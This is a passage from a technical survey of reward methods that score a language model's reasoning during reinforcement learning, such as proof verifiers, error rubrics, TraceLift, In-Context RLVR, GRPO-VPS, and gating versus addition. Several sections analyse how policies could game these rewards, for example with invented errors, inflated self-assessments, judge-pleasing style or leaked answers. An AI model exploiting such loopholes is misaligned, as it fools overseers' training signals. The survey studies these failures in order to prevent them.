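| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The proof is complete and rigorous, with every step clearly justified |
| 0.5 | The overall logic is sound, but there are minor errors or missing details |
| 0 | The proof has a fatal logical error or a critical gap |

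Their judge, which they call a verifier, receives the problem, the proof and this standard, but no reference solution. It lists the errors it finds and then gives a score.

A prompt alone was not enough to make the verifier reliable. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs, generated proofs with an earlier DeepSeek model, and had mathematicians score a sample of them. They then trained the verifier by reinforcement learning with the reward

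1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

This reward has the same weakness as an answer check. If a proof deserves 0, a verifier that gives it 0 earns full reward, even if the errors it lists don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore added a second check, called meta-verification. Mathematicians graded the verifier's analyses on whether the reported errors were real and justified the score. The researchers trained a second model to predict those grades and multiplied the verifier's reward by the predicted grade, so a correct score with invented errors earned little.

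After this training, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The second model supplied both the quality grades and the training reward, so some of the rise could reflect the verifier learning what that model grades highly.

Next, Shao and colleagues used GRPO to train a model to write proofs. They had noticed that a model asked to check its own proof tended to call it correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. So they had the model write each proof and then assess it by the same standard. If s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the model's own score, and m is the quality of its self-assessment, the reward for a correctly formatted response is

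R = 0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)m

Suppose the proof is worthless. If the model claims it is perfect, the reward is 0. If the model accurately describes what is wrong and gives the proof a score of 0, the reward is 0.24. For a proof that deserves 0.5, an accurate assessment earns a total of 0.62, while claiming a perfect score earns at most 0.50. The only way to earn 1 is to write a perfect proof and assess it correctly, so the model does best by finding and fixing its errors before it finishes.

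As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. Shao and colleagues replaced human scoring with repeated checks by the models:

1. The verifier analyses a new proof many times.
2. The system reviews every analysis that reports an error several times, and accepts it if most of the reviews confirm the error.
3. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score pass this review, the proof gets that score. If no analysis reports a genuine error, it gets 1.
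4. The system discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

This works because confirming a reported error is easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training, the automatic scores replaced human ones entirely, and in spot checks they agreed well with experts' judgments.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These results took a lot of computation. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs, assessed each of them 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the final proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier being right. The model also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, but its own verifier graded those proofs.

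These results are the best evidence that training can work with one standard and no reference solutions. They don't show how the standard compares with a marking scheme for each problem, because Shao and colleagues didn't train a model that way for comparison. The method mostly shifts the human work from writing criteria for 17,503 problems to scoring proofs and analyses. Mathematicians have to score enough of them for the models to learn to tell minor errors from fatal ones.

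### Criteria shared within a subject

Criteria can also be written for a single subject, making them more specific than a universal standard without requiring a rubric for every problem. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, build such criteria from a model's mistakes. They give a language model problems, correct solutions and wrong attempts, and have it list the errors behind the wrong answers. Each entry has a short description of the error, advice on how to recognize it, and a keyword for the kind of problem in which it can occur. An entry under "division" might describe dividing by an expression that could be zero.

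To grade a new attempt, the judge chooses the keywords that apply and checks only for the errors listed under them. An attempt with any of these errors counts as wrong. In effect, the judge builds a rubric for each problem from a shared set of criteria.

Weir and colleagues first tested whether this helps a judge recognize wrong attempts. They used lists of about 250 errors each for software, mathematics and chemical engineering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught more wrong attempts with the lists than without them. Its overall accuracy improved less, because it also rejected more correct attempts.

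For reinforcement learning, the researchers built a new list of criteria from 200 wrong attempts at mathematics problems and gave it to a small judge, Amazon Nova Lite, which had no reference answers. The policy, Qwen3-4B, solved 5.5% of the 340 test problems before this training. After training, it solved 10.5% when the judge had no list, 15.2% when the judge had the list, and 16.1% when an ordinary answer check replaced the judge. The list therefore closed most of the gap between the unaided judge and the answer check.

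The difference between 10.5% and 15.2% is about 16 problems, and each figure is the best score at any point in training. The list also worked best with an added penalty for very short reasoning, which would make the comparison unfair if the unaided judge's run had no such penalty. Weir and colleagues say their method needs less than 20% as many known answers as RLVR, but this appears to exclude the 1,600 reference solutions they used to fine-tune the policy beforehand. On software problems, the policy trained with the list solved two of the 80 test problems (2.5%), and the one trained without it solved none.

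In formal logic, a program can check some of the shared criteria. *Rubric as Reward*, a 2026 workshop paper unrelated to Rubrics as Rewards, describes a reward with five criteria for logic problems. A program checks that the answer is correct, the format is right, and each step is valid. It checks the steps with Z3, software that can determine whether a statement follows from others. The other two criteria, whether the reasoning uses the premises well and whether it is complete, require judgment.

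The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model with five different rewards and tested it on 166 hard problems. The best reward gave the machine-checked criteria separate weights, and the model trained with it reached 51.8% accuracy, 6.6 points above the baseline. The difference is about 11 problems, so it could partly be chance. Training also improved the machine-checked qualities while making the other two worse, even when accuracy hardly changed. A program that checks every step can therefore remove the need to trust a judge, but only for the qualities it covers and only when the premises can be written in formal logic.

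### How many qualities does a judge measure?

Lists of general criteria usually include several qualities. For example, the reward model in TraceLift, a method that rewards reasoning for its usefulness, scores five. But a judge's scores for different qualities may mostly measure the same thing.

In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rate reasoning traces from nine models, each run on six benchmarks. It rated the traces from 1 to 5 on faithfulness (the reasoning is consistent and has no unjustified leaps), coherence (the steps flow logically), utility (each step is correct and helps solve the problem) and factuality (the claims are accurate and based on the problem).

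Across these combinations, faithfulness, coherence and utility correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.98. Factuality correlated less with the other three, at 0.35 to 0.61. Ranking the models by faithfulness alone gave almost the same order as using all four scores (correlation of 0.994).

Good reasoners may tend to have all three closely related qualities. The definitions also overlap, since the judge deducts points for unjustified leaps under faithfulness and for missing connections under coherence. The judge may also have based all three scores on one overall impression, especially as it had the correct answer. Averaging could also hide differences between individual traces, because a strong model tends to score well on everything. The data don't distinguish between these explanations. Pathak and colleagues compared the judge with ten human annotators and found a correlation of 0.73,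 which shows that the judge's scores broadly track human ones but not that people can tell the three qualities apart.

Pathak and colleagues used the scores to evaluate models and did not train on them, but the correlations matter for training too. If a reward averages the four scores, roughly three quarters of it goes to one quality, which might be called logical soundness, and a quarter to factual accuracy. The extra criteria also do little to cancel out the judge's errors. If the errors on n criteria are equally large and each pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error, relative to that of a single criterion, is

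(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If three criteria have independent errors, averaging them reduces the error variance to 0.33 of that of a single criterion. If the errors have a correlation ρ of 0.94, the figure is 0.96, so averaging removes almost none of the noise. This calculation is only an illustration, because the reported correlations are between average scores and not between errors on single traces. But it does suggest that Bhattarai and colleagues' case for partial credit is weaker when the criteria are several words for the same quality. Criteria from a problem's own rubric, such as a formula and a dose, are more likely to be independent.

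Reasoning traces sometimes score much higher for factuality than for logical soundness. Phi-4-Reasoning, a model from Microsoft, often solved a problem correctly and then repeated itself at length. One such trace got a 5 for factuality, because everything in it was true, and a 2 for each of the other qualities.

Another of their examples shows how such criteria could discourage a model from checking its work. A model had to find the greatest common factor of 6432 and 132 and add 11. It first found a factor of 4 and an answer of 15, then went back, factored both numbers, and found the correct factor, 12. It repeated the calculation, confirmed the result with another method, and correctly answered 23. The judge gave this trace a 2 on all four qualities, even though the model had corrected its own mistake.

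### Why the results conflict

Differences in wording probably explain part of the conflict. The four criteria in RaR-Predefined describe a good response, while the criteria that worked better describe errors in reasoning. The most direct evidence is from Weir and colleagues, who found the same judge much more useful with a list of errors than without one. Mang and colleagues gave a grader only six error descriptions, and it also beat a general process reward model, although the two were different models. Looking for a named mistake may be easier for a judge than deciding whether reasoning is good in general.

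The PRIME runs with smaller judges showed that the strength of the judge matters. It probably matters more for general criteria than for rubrics, because a rubric can supply knowledge that the judge lacks. This would fit Gunjal and colleagues' finding that rubrics helped the smallest judges most at telling good responses from bad ones. It could also help explain why their general checklist failed with gpt-4o-mini as the judge, though they did not try it with a stronger judge.

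A judge can be useful without a reference answer, and having one doesn't guarantee that it will be. Shao and colleagues' verifier worked without one after extensive training, while the judge in *Genesis* had full reference reasoning but added little to an answer check. A reference can still make up for what a judge doesn't know. The judge in PRIME had the correct answer to every question, which may be why the derivation check helped even on GPQA-Diamond, whose problems require specialist knowledge.

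How much a general standard leaves out depends on the type of task. The basic requirement for any proof is that its steps are valid and establish the conclusion. A good answer to a medical question has to contain particular facts, which vary from patient to patient. General criteria should therefore work better for proofs than for medical advice, unless the judge already knows the facts.

These results suggest that a problem's rubric helps mainly by giving the judge information, and that general criteria can replace it when the judge can get that information another way. This is an inference, because none of these experiments compared general reasoning criteria with problem-specific rubrics while keeping the judge and the reference answer the same. Jia and colleagues came closest by testing a judge with and without rubrics, but their rubrics also told the judge what a solution should find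 in the image, so the gain may have come from that information rather than from separate criteria for each problem.

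## Rewarding reasoning for its measured usefulness

A trainer can measure how much a reasoning trace helps instead of asking a judge whether it is good. The trace is presumably useful if a second model solves the problem more often after reading it, or if it makes the policy more confident in the right answer. The same measurement works for every problem, so nobody has to write criteria for each one. However, a trace containing only the right answer would help too.

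### A planner and an executor

*Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceLift, a method that splits reasoning and answering between two models. The policy, called the planner, writes only the reasoning. The executor reads the problem and the reasoning, then writes the final answer or code, which a program checks. Training doesn't change the executor, so any improvement has to come from the planner's reasoning.

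In one TraceLift programming task, the code must check whether a string consists of lowercase letters, an underscore and more lowercase letters. The untrained planner described the right pattern but didn't say that the whole string had to match it, so the executor's code could accept a longer string that only contained the pattern. After TraceLift training, the planner specified a match from the first character to the last. A judge reading for clarity might miss this difference, even though it determines whether the code passes its tests.

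To measure how much a trace helps, the executor attempts the problem several times with the trace and several times without it. The uplift is

u = success rate with the trace − success rate without it

It ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that the trace made the executor worse.

### Learning to grade traces

An executor can succeed using a trace that contains serious errors, so TraceLift also uses a reward model to score the trace's quality. To train it, Han and colleagues built a dataset from 3,000 grade-school mathematics problems and 3,000 programming problems. Each problem comes with a sound reference trace and several flawed versions, which a language model made by inserting one type of error into each and leaving most of the text unchanged. Each subject has seven error types. In mathematics they include arithmetic slips, mismatched units, unsupported jumps and long passages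 with no mathematical content. In programming they include missing edge cases and plans that would run too slowly.

A judge with access to the correct answer or code then scored every trace on five general criteria for the subject. For mathematics, these were understanding of the problem, strategy, coherence, correct calculation and support for the answer. For code, the last two were replaced by whether the trace supported the final program and whether it avoided simply giving that program away. The reward model learned to predict the scores from the problem and the trace alone, and to rank the reference above the flawed versions. It outputs a quality score q between 0 and 1.

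On held-out mathematics problems, the reward model scored the reference trace above a flawed one in 99.2% of 1,887 pairs. But the instructions for making the flawed traces required the flawed reasoning to lead to a wrong answer, so a model could do well just by noticing wrong answers. The result is therefore weak evidence that the reward model can recognize bad reasoning with a right answer, which an answer check misses.

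### Multiplying quality by uplift

The reward for a trace is

R = 0.5V + 0.5qu

where V is 1 if the executor's scored attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose the executor succeeds in two of eight tries without the trace and in six of eight with it, which is an uplift of 0.5. If the quality score is 0.8 and the scored attempt succeeds, the reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.70. The table compares this with three other cases.

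| Successes without and with the trace | Uplift | Quality | Scored attempt | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8, then 6 of 8 | +0.5 | 0.8 | Succeeds | 0.70 |
| 2 of 8, then 6 of 8 | +0.5 | 0.2 | Succeeds | 0.55 |
| 6 of 8, then 2 of 8 | −0.5 | 0.8 | Fails | −0.20 |
| 6 of 8, then 2 of 8 | −0.5 | 0.2 | Fails | −0.05 |

When the uplift is negative, the formula penalizes a high-quality trace more than a poor one. Han and colleagues intend this, because a trace that looks good but misleads the executor deserves a larger penalty. That makes sense if the trace contains an error that the reward model missed, but if the trace is sound and the executor misunderstood it, the formula penalizes the planner more for better reasoning.

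Uplift can also be negative by chance. Han and colleagues measure it from three tries with the trace and three without. If the executor succeeds half the time and the trace makes no difference, the measured uplift will still be negative 34% of the time and positive equally often. These errors cancel out over many traces, but multiplying uplift by quality makes them largest for the traces with the highest quality scores.

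Averaged over the executor's randomness, TraceLift's reward equals a constant for the problem plus 0.5(1 + q)u. GRPO subtracts the constant, so the quality score q can at most double the effect of the uplift u, and it has no effect when the trace doesn't change how often the executor succeeds. In the baker problem, if the executor always found 29 on its own, the planner would get a reward of 0.5 for both the correct working and the version with two errors that cancel. If the executor always failed without a trace and always succeeded with either one, quality scores of 0.9 and 0.3 would give rewards of 0.95 and 0.65.

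### Gains over training on success alone

Han and colleagues compared TraceLift with execution-only training, in which the planner's reward depends only on whether the executor succeeds. They tested each planner on four programming and four mathematics benchmarks and averaged the results over three runs.

| Model | Code, execution only | Code, TraceLift | Mathematics, execution only | Mathematics, TraceLift |
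|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.3% | 54.9% | 64.7% | 69.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 32.5% | 34.5% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9% | 68.3% | 71.5% | 72.3% |

TraceLift outperformed execution-only training on every benchmark with all three models. The gains ranged from 2.0 to 2.6 points in code and from 0.8 to 4.5 in mathematics. About 40% of the 4.5-point gain came from SVAMP, a small set of simple word problems on which accuracy rose from 68.7% to 89.7%. Those runs trained only a small set of added weights. When Han and colleagues trained all of the model's weights, execution-only training reached 83.7% on SVAMP, and TraceLift's overall advantage in mathematics shrank to 1.8 points, while its advantage in code stayed at 2.4.

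TraceLift's traces averaged 136 tokens, compared with 166 for execution-only training, so the gains did not come from writing more. Its mathematics planners also did at least as well as their execution-only counterparts when they wrote the final answers themselves, so their reasoning was useful beyond helping the executor.

Other runs on code tested the parts of the reward. When the quality score counted without the uplift, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 51.5%, slightly below execution-only training. Rewarding traces for high quality scores did not help unless the traces also helped the executor. Qwen2.5-7B also scored about 51.5% when an ordinary language model, prompted with the same five criteria, replaced the trained reward model. The prompted model gave a perfect score to 573 of 600 traces, so it barely distinguished between them.

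A judge that gives every trace the same score should, on average, lead to the same ranking as execution-only training, which scored 52.3%. The 0.7-point difference between the two gives a rough idea of the noise in these comparisons. TraceLift scored 54.9% with its usual three tries, 53.8% with one and 53.2% with five. Extra tries make the uplift estimate more accurate, so chance seems a more likely explanation for the drop at five than Han and colleagues' suggestion that too much averaging blurs useful differences between traces. Some of the 2.6-point gain over execution-only training could also be chance, but probably not all of it, because the gains were consistent across three models.

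### Solutions as worked examples

A trace can also help a model solve other problems. Language models often do better on a problem when the prompt includes a worked solution to a different one. In *Good Reasoning Makes Good Demonstrations*, Mei, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue that a clear and complete solution should be a better example than a confused one that happens to reach the right answer.

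They measure this with a quantity called Evidence Gain. For a question q and a trace r, they take a set of other questions p with trusted solutions s, and compute

Δ = average of [log P(s | q, r, p) − log P(s | p)]

where P is the probability that the policy assigns to the trusted solution. A positive Δ means that reading the trace makes good solutions to other problems more likely.

To find out whether this reflects quality, they collected traces with correct answers from two small reasoning models and had DeepSeek-V3.2 grade them from 1 to 5. Evidence Gain correlated with the grades at 0.41 for the smaller model and 0.44 for the larger. Response length, the model's confidence and agreement with the majority answer all had correlations below 0.2 in absolute value.

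However, the grades partly reflect tidiness. The grading instructions treat frequent uses of "wait" and messy exploration as warning signs, even when the answer is right. In the smaller model, Evidence Gain correlated more with clarity (0.45) than with completeness (0.27). A preference for tidiness suits written solutions better than hidden reasoning.

Computing Evidence Gain directly is slow. Scoring about 12,000 traces against 100 trusted solutions takes around 80 hours on an H800, a high-end Nvidia chip. Mei and colleagues avoid this calculation with In-Context RLVR, which reverses the order. They put a random trusted question and its solution in the prompt before the policy attempts a training question, then reward only the final answer, as usual.

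The reversal relies on Bayes' rule. If reading trace r makes solution s 1.5 times as likely, then reading s makes r 1.5 times as likely. Suppose two correct traces would each appear in 10% of rollouts, and only the first makes the trusted solution more likely, by a factor of 1.5. With that solution in the prompt, the first trace appears in 15% of rollouts and the second still appears in 10%. Both earn a reward of 1, but training reinforces the first more often. On average, this has the same effect as multiplying each trace's reward by a weight that grows with its Evidence Gain.

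The proof assumes that a question without its solution gives the policy no information about how to answer another question. In a test, adding an unrelated question changed the log-probability of a trace by an average of 3.8%, which Mei and colleagues consider negligible. But long traces have very low probabilities. If a trace's log-probability is −500, a 3.8% change is 19, which multiplies or divides its probability by more than 100 million. The proof therefore motivates the method more than it guarantees that the method works as described.

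The trusted solutions came from DeepSeek-R1. Mei and colleagues gave it 2,000 problems, discarded wrong answers, and used the polished responses without the hidden reasoning. After setting some aside for analysis, they had 1,082 solutions, at a total cost of about $50. Six of the eight rollouts in each group had a solution in the prompt. The trained policy gets no examples when it is tested.

Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 56.4% with the method, compared with 53.9% with DAPO, and a 7-billion-parameter model scored 67.8%, compared with 65.3%. The smaller model also scored 2.3 points higher than with GRPO. The gains were largest on the hardest problems, and each training step took less than 5% longer.

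Both starting models had already learned from R1's solutions before this training, but the runs with DAPO alone did not use these 1,082 solutions. Part of the gain may therefore come from seeing more of a stronger model's work rather than from the reweighting. The quality of the solutions also mattered. When Mei and colleagues used solutions from DeepSeek-V3.1, which they describe as a non-reasoning model, the averages were 55.7% and 66.4%, higher than with DAPO alone but lower than with R1's solutions.

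### Following the policy's confidence in the answer

*GRPO-VPS* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) needs neither an executor nor worked solutions. It divides each trace into segments at the points where the policy was most uncertain about the next token. At the end of each segment, it appends the correct answer and records the probability the policy assigns to it. A segment's progress score, ΔCₖ, is the change in that probability since the previous boundary. *AutoPSV* (2024) had already used changes in a verifier's confidence to find faulty steps. Causal importance also relies on cutting a trace short, but it tracks the model's own answer, correct or not.

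GRPO-VPS adds the progress score to the usual advantage, so different parts of a rollout can get different amounts of credit:

advantage of segment k = (rollout's reward − group's average reward) + 1.2ΔCₖ

In the baker problem, suppose half of the rollouts are right and the policy initially gives 29 a probability of 0.10. The probability rises to 0.60 after the policy writes 6 × 8 = 48. It then rises to 0.95 if the next step is 48 − 19 = 29, or falls to 0.05 if the next step is 48 − 19 = 31.

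| Segment | Change in probability | Advantage from the answer | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 8 = 48, in the right rollout | +0.50 | +0.50 | +1.10 |
| 48 − 19 = 29 | +0.35 | +0.50 | +0.92 |
| 6 × 8 = 48, in the wrong rollout | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.10 |
| 48 − 19 = 31 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −1.16 |

The correct multiplication now gets a small positive advantage even though the rollout failed, and the faulty subtraction gets most of the penalty. GRPO alone would have penalized both steps equally. The progress scores in a trace add up to the final probability minus the initial one, so the policy can't raise the total by making an error and then recovering from it.

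GRPO-VPS averaged 43.6% accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 41.0% for GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 52.3%, compared with 51.2% for GRPO. Its responses were 11% to 14% shorter than GRPO's. Training with an existing process reward model gave 40.7% and 52.0%, so the two kinds of process reward performed almost equally well at the larger size.

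The progress score cannot replace the answer check. On the MATH test set, a policy trained with the progress score alone reached 50.1%, compared with 68.8% with the answer check alone and 72.0% with both.

Wang and colleagues also compared progress scores with the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected. After they removed steps labelled neutral, the F1 score was between 0.75 and 0.80 for models of different sizes. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what share of the steps were good. If 60% were, calling every step good would give an F1 of 0.75.

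Progress scores may also discourage checking. Once the policy is almost certain to give the right answer, another check can hardly raise that probability and may lower it. In one of the paper's examples, a passage in which the model double-checks its result seems to score −0.3. This could partly explain why responses became shorter.

### When the trace just states the answer

If a trace for the baker problem consisted only of "the answer is 29", an executor could copy it and get the same uplift as from a full derivation. This is the answer-leakage objection. The policy doesn't have the answer key, so it must still work out the answer or guess it to earn the reward. But a measure of usefulness that responds mainly to the answer adds little to an ordinary answer check, and rewards the same lucky guesses.

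Leakage is a greater risk when the writer of a trace already knows the answer. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models shown the answer tend to state it early and then argue toward it. In one comparison, a student model trained on traces written with the answer gave the correct answer within the first fifth of its reasoning 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% for a student trained on traces written without it. The first student wrote longer reasoning but scored worse.

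How much leakage matters depends on whether the model reading a trace must answer immediately or can continue reasoning. *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen et al., 2026) tested both conditions by giving weaker models progressively longer portions of stronger models' traces on AIME problems. When the readers had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only after the trace had stated the answer. When they could continue reasoning, 88.1% came before that point. Some of those early successes needed no help, since the readers could solve between 16% and 46% of the problems on their own, but partial traces still improved their accuracy.

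GRPO-VPS resembles the test in which the reader must answer immediately. On competition problems, much of a trace's progress score may therefore go to the sentence that states the answer, and a Miracle Step could get the highest score in the trace. The strongest evidence against this concern is the score's agreement with human labels, which suggests that it also reflects useful steps before the answer, but that evidence is limited.

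An early rise in confidence can be a sign of reward hacking. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) detects such hacking by cutting reasoning traces short. Models that exploit a loophole can pass the check with only the start of their reasoning, while models that solve the problem usually need nearly all of it.

TraceLift relies on its quality score to discourage bare answers. Suppose the executor always fails without a trace and always succeeds with one. A bare answer with a quality score of 0 would then earn 0.5, more than half of the 0.95 that a derivation with a score of 0.9 would earn.

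The protection is also weaker in mathematics, where none of the five dimensions directly penalizes giving away the answer. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the task is to compute 99² + 99 + 1, and the trained planner's trace ends with 9801 + 99 + 1 = 9901, which leaves the executor nothing to do. A derivation should normally end with its result, but when it does, uplift mostly measures whether the planner was right. Uplift is more informative for code, where the executor still has to turn the plan into a program.

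A trainer could penalize leakage directly. In *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026), a helper model rewrites questions to make them easier for another model to solve. The helper loses reward if the rewritten question makes the correct answer too predictable before the other model starts solving it. The same penalty would not work for a complete solution, which is supposed to make its answer predictable, but it might work for the opening of one.

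Another option is to remove the end of the trace. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) keep a randomly chosen 30% to 90% of each trace, counted from the start, and have a frozen second model continue from there. The policy earns an extra reward if the second model reaches the right answer. The cut often removes the stated answer and leaves the second model room to reason. But it never removes an answer given in the first line, so the reward may encourage the policy to state its answer early.

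With Qwen2.5-7B, this method, called RLTR, reached 14.8% accuracy on AIME 2024, compared with 11.6% for answer rewards. With Llama-3.1-8B, its accuracy on MATH-500 was 45.0%, five points lower than with answer rewards, although the most common answer among 64 attempts was correct more often than with answer rewards. Accuracy also depended on the reader. A Qwen policy scored 77.0% on MATH-500 with a Qwen reader and 74.0% with a Llama reader of the same size.

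Usefulness to a reader is also not the same as good reasoning. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested how well weak models could continue partial traces from twelve reasoning models. The more accurate models tended to write slightly less useful traces, and the most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for usefulness. A strong model may skip steps that a weak reader needs, even if its reasoning is sound. The rankings stayed similar when Roytburg and colleagues excluded every partial trace that contained the answer, so leaked answers do not explain them. But none of these models had been trained to be useful to the weak readers, and a model trained for that might learn to leak answers.

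Mei and colleagues have the strongest reply, because they measure how much a trace helps with other problems. Knowing that the baker has 29 rolls left doesn't help solve an equation. The method and the explanation carry over, although a neat explanation of a bad method might carry over too.

### What the methods still need

None of these methods needs a rubric for each problem, but all four use known answers or tests in training.

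| Method | What it needs besides answers or tests | Extra work during training |
|---|---|---|
| TraceLift | An executor and a reward model trained on sound and flawed traces | Three executor tries with each trace and three without one, plus quality scoring |
| In-Context RLVR | Worked solutions from a strong model | Less than 5% more time per step |
| GRPO-VPS | Nothing | One extra pass of the policy over each trace |
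| RLTR | A frozen second model | One continuation per trace, about 7% more computation |

These methods need known answers, which limits where they can replace rubrics. A medical recommendation or an informal proof often has no short answer whose probability a trainer could track, and no program that could check an executor's version of it. Evidence Gain is a partial exception, because scoring a trace with it requires trusted solutions to other problems but not to the one the trace addresses. It could in principle score work that nobody can check, but Mei and colleagues tested it only on traces whose answers were known to be right.

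## Combining a reasoning score with the answer check

Most trainers who score a model's reasoning also check its answer, so they need a rule for combining the two. GRPO-VPS adds its progress score to the advantage from the answer check, TraceLift multiplies quality by uplift, and PRIME gives a reward only if the answer and the derivation both pass. The rule can matter as much as the reasoning score itself, because it determines whether a well-argued wrong answer can receive a higher reward than a badly argued right one, and whether the policy learns anything from a problem it never solves.

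### Adding and gating

The simplest way to combine the two scores is to add them. In *BoT-GRPO* (2026), for example, each token's reward is a weighted sum of a score for the whole response and a score for the step that contains the token. The main alternative is gating, where the reasoning score counts only if another condition holds, usually that the answer is correct.

Suppose the policy writes four solutions, two with correct answers and two with wrong ones. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a judge scores the reasoning in each solution from 0 to 1.

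| Answer | Reasoning score | Reward by addition | Advantage | Gated reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 1.9 | +1.32 | 1.9 | +1.33 |
| Right | 0.3 | 1.3 | +0.42 | 1.3 | +0.60 |
| Wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.34 | 0 | −0.97 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.40 | 0 | −0.97 |

An answer check alone would give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Both rules improve on this by separating the two right solutions, but they treat the wrong ones differently. Addition barely penalizes the wrong solution that scored 0.8, which is reasonable if its only mistake was in the last line. Gating penalizes it as heavily as the wrong solution that scored 0.1, but this also means the policy gains nothing by making its wrong solutions look better.

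Adding the scores becomes riskier as the reasoning score gets more weight. Above two-thirds of the total, the wrong solution with a score of 0.8 earns a higher reward than the right one with a score of 0.3. At a weight of 80%, their rewards are 0.64 and 0.44, and their advantages are +0.39 and −0.26, so the update makes the wrong solution more likely and the right one less likely. With gating, a wrong answer can never earn a higher reward than a right one.

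Now suppose that all four solutions are wrong, with reasoning scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Gating gives each a reward of 0, so the policy learns nothing. Addition gives advantages of +1.30, +0.56, −0.56 and −1.30. This is the best argument for addition, because the policy often fails every attempt at a hard problem. But the update then depends entirely on the judge, and GRPO magnifies small differences when it divides by the standard deviation. Scores of 0.48, 0.46, 0.43 and 0.41 would produce the same advantages, even if gaps that small were only noise.

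Gating has the same weakness when every answer is right. Every solution earns the same point for its answer, so the point cancels and the reasoning scores alone determine the advantages. The right solution with the lowest score is then penalized. If the four scores were 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.87, the last solution's advantage would be −1.34. Gating therefore limits what the policy can gain from wrong answers with high reasoning scores, but a policy that solves most of its problems can still raise its reward by writing its right answers in a style the judge scores highly.

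### Reasoning credit for right answers only

*LongTraceRL* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses gating to train models to answer questions about document collections up to 128,000 tokens long. Each question requires following a chain of eight links between Wikipedia articles. A model can get the right answer by luck. In one example, the model correctly answered "Moroccan-Swedish" after citing "Love Game" instead of "Just Dance", which was part of the chain.

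The rubric for a question is the list of people, places and things that the chain passes through. The language model that writes the question also provides this list, so the rubric requires little extra work. A response's reasoning score is the share of the list that it mentions, divided by the highest share in its group. The reward is

R = 0.7 + 0.3 × reasoning score, if the answer is right

R = 0, if the answer is wrong

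If the best response in the group mentions six items on the list and another right response mentions three, they earn 1.0 and 0.85.

Lin and colleagues gate the score because a policy could otherwise earn credit by copying names from the documents. To test the gate, they trained a second copy of a 4-billion-parameter model with the same weights but no gate. Averaged over five benchmarks of reasoning about long texts, the model scored 53.3% before training, 53.7% after training on answers alone, 57.1% with the ungated reward and 59.0% with the gated one. Adding the reasoning score without the gate therefore improved on answer rewards by 3.4 points, and the gate added another 1.9. The ungated model did better than the gated one on one of the five benchmarks.

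Lin and colleagues think that the ungated policy learned to list names, but their training curves don't clearly support this. A policy that listed names should have mentioned more of the right ones, yet the ungated run scored lower on both the names and the answers. Its total reward was higher, but partly because wrong responses could earn credit only in that run. A simpler explanation is that partial credit for wrong answers diverted some of the training from getting answers right.

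The gate also helped control response length. Rewarding mentions encouraged longer responses, and around step 120 many reached the 32,000-token limit before giving an answer. The gate gave these responses no reward, and the policy went back to shorter ones for a while. Without a gate, an unfinished response could still receive credit for every name it had mentioned.

The reasoning score helped the other two models less. It raised the average from 42.9% to 43.8% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 62.3% to 63.7% for a 30-billion-parameter one. All these figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, which tends to overstate every method's performance.

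For code, a set of tests can decide whether the reasoning score counts. In *ReCode*, first published as *Posterior-GRPO*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a program one point for passing every test and add a reasoning score between 0 and 1 only if it passes. They warn that if the reasoning score is added whether or not the program passes, a policy can raise that score without writing more correct programs. They also point out that the reasoning score lets the policy keep learning from problems it always solves.

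The scorer uses general criteria. A language model wrote reasoning for programming problems, then rewrote it to be better or worse in factual accuracy, logical rigor or coherence, and the scorer was trained to rate the better versions higher. It was not very good at judging reasoning that had not been deliberately altered. On 219 pairs of such traces, which people had checked, it chose the better one 62.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for GPT-4-Turbo and 50% for guessing.

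Even so, the reasoning score helped. A 7-billion-parameter coding model's average over nine test scores rose from 50.4% before training to 54.9% with answer and format rewards, and to 58.5% with the gated reasoning score added. In one example, the task was to decide whether a number is a perfect square. The model trained without the reasoning reward wrote a program that didn't handle negative numbers and passed only the basic tests, while the model trained with it accounted for them from the start. The example also shows a limit of gating, because if the training tests had been that basic, the faulty program would have passed the gate and earned reasoning credit too.

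### Full credit for getting the facts right

Bi and colleagues use nearly the opposite rule in their method, RGR-GRPO. Their rubrics contain factual criteria, which cover intermediate and final results, and process criteria, which cover essential steps and valid logic. A response that meets all the factual criteria earns a reward of 1, whatever its score on the process criteria. Any other response earns a reward equal to the weighted fraction of all criteria that it meets.

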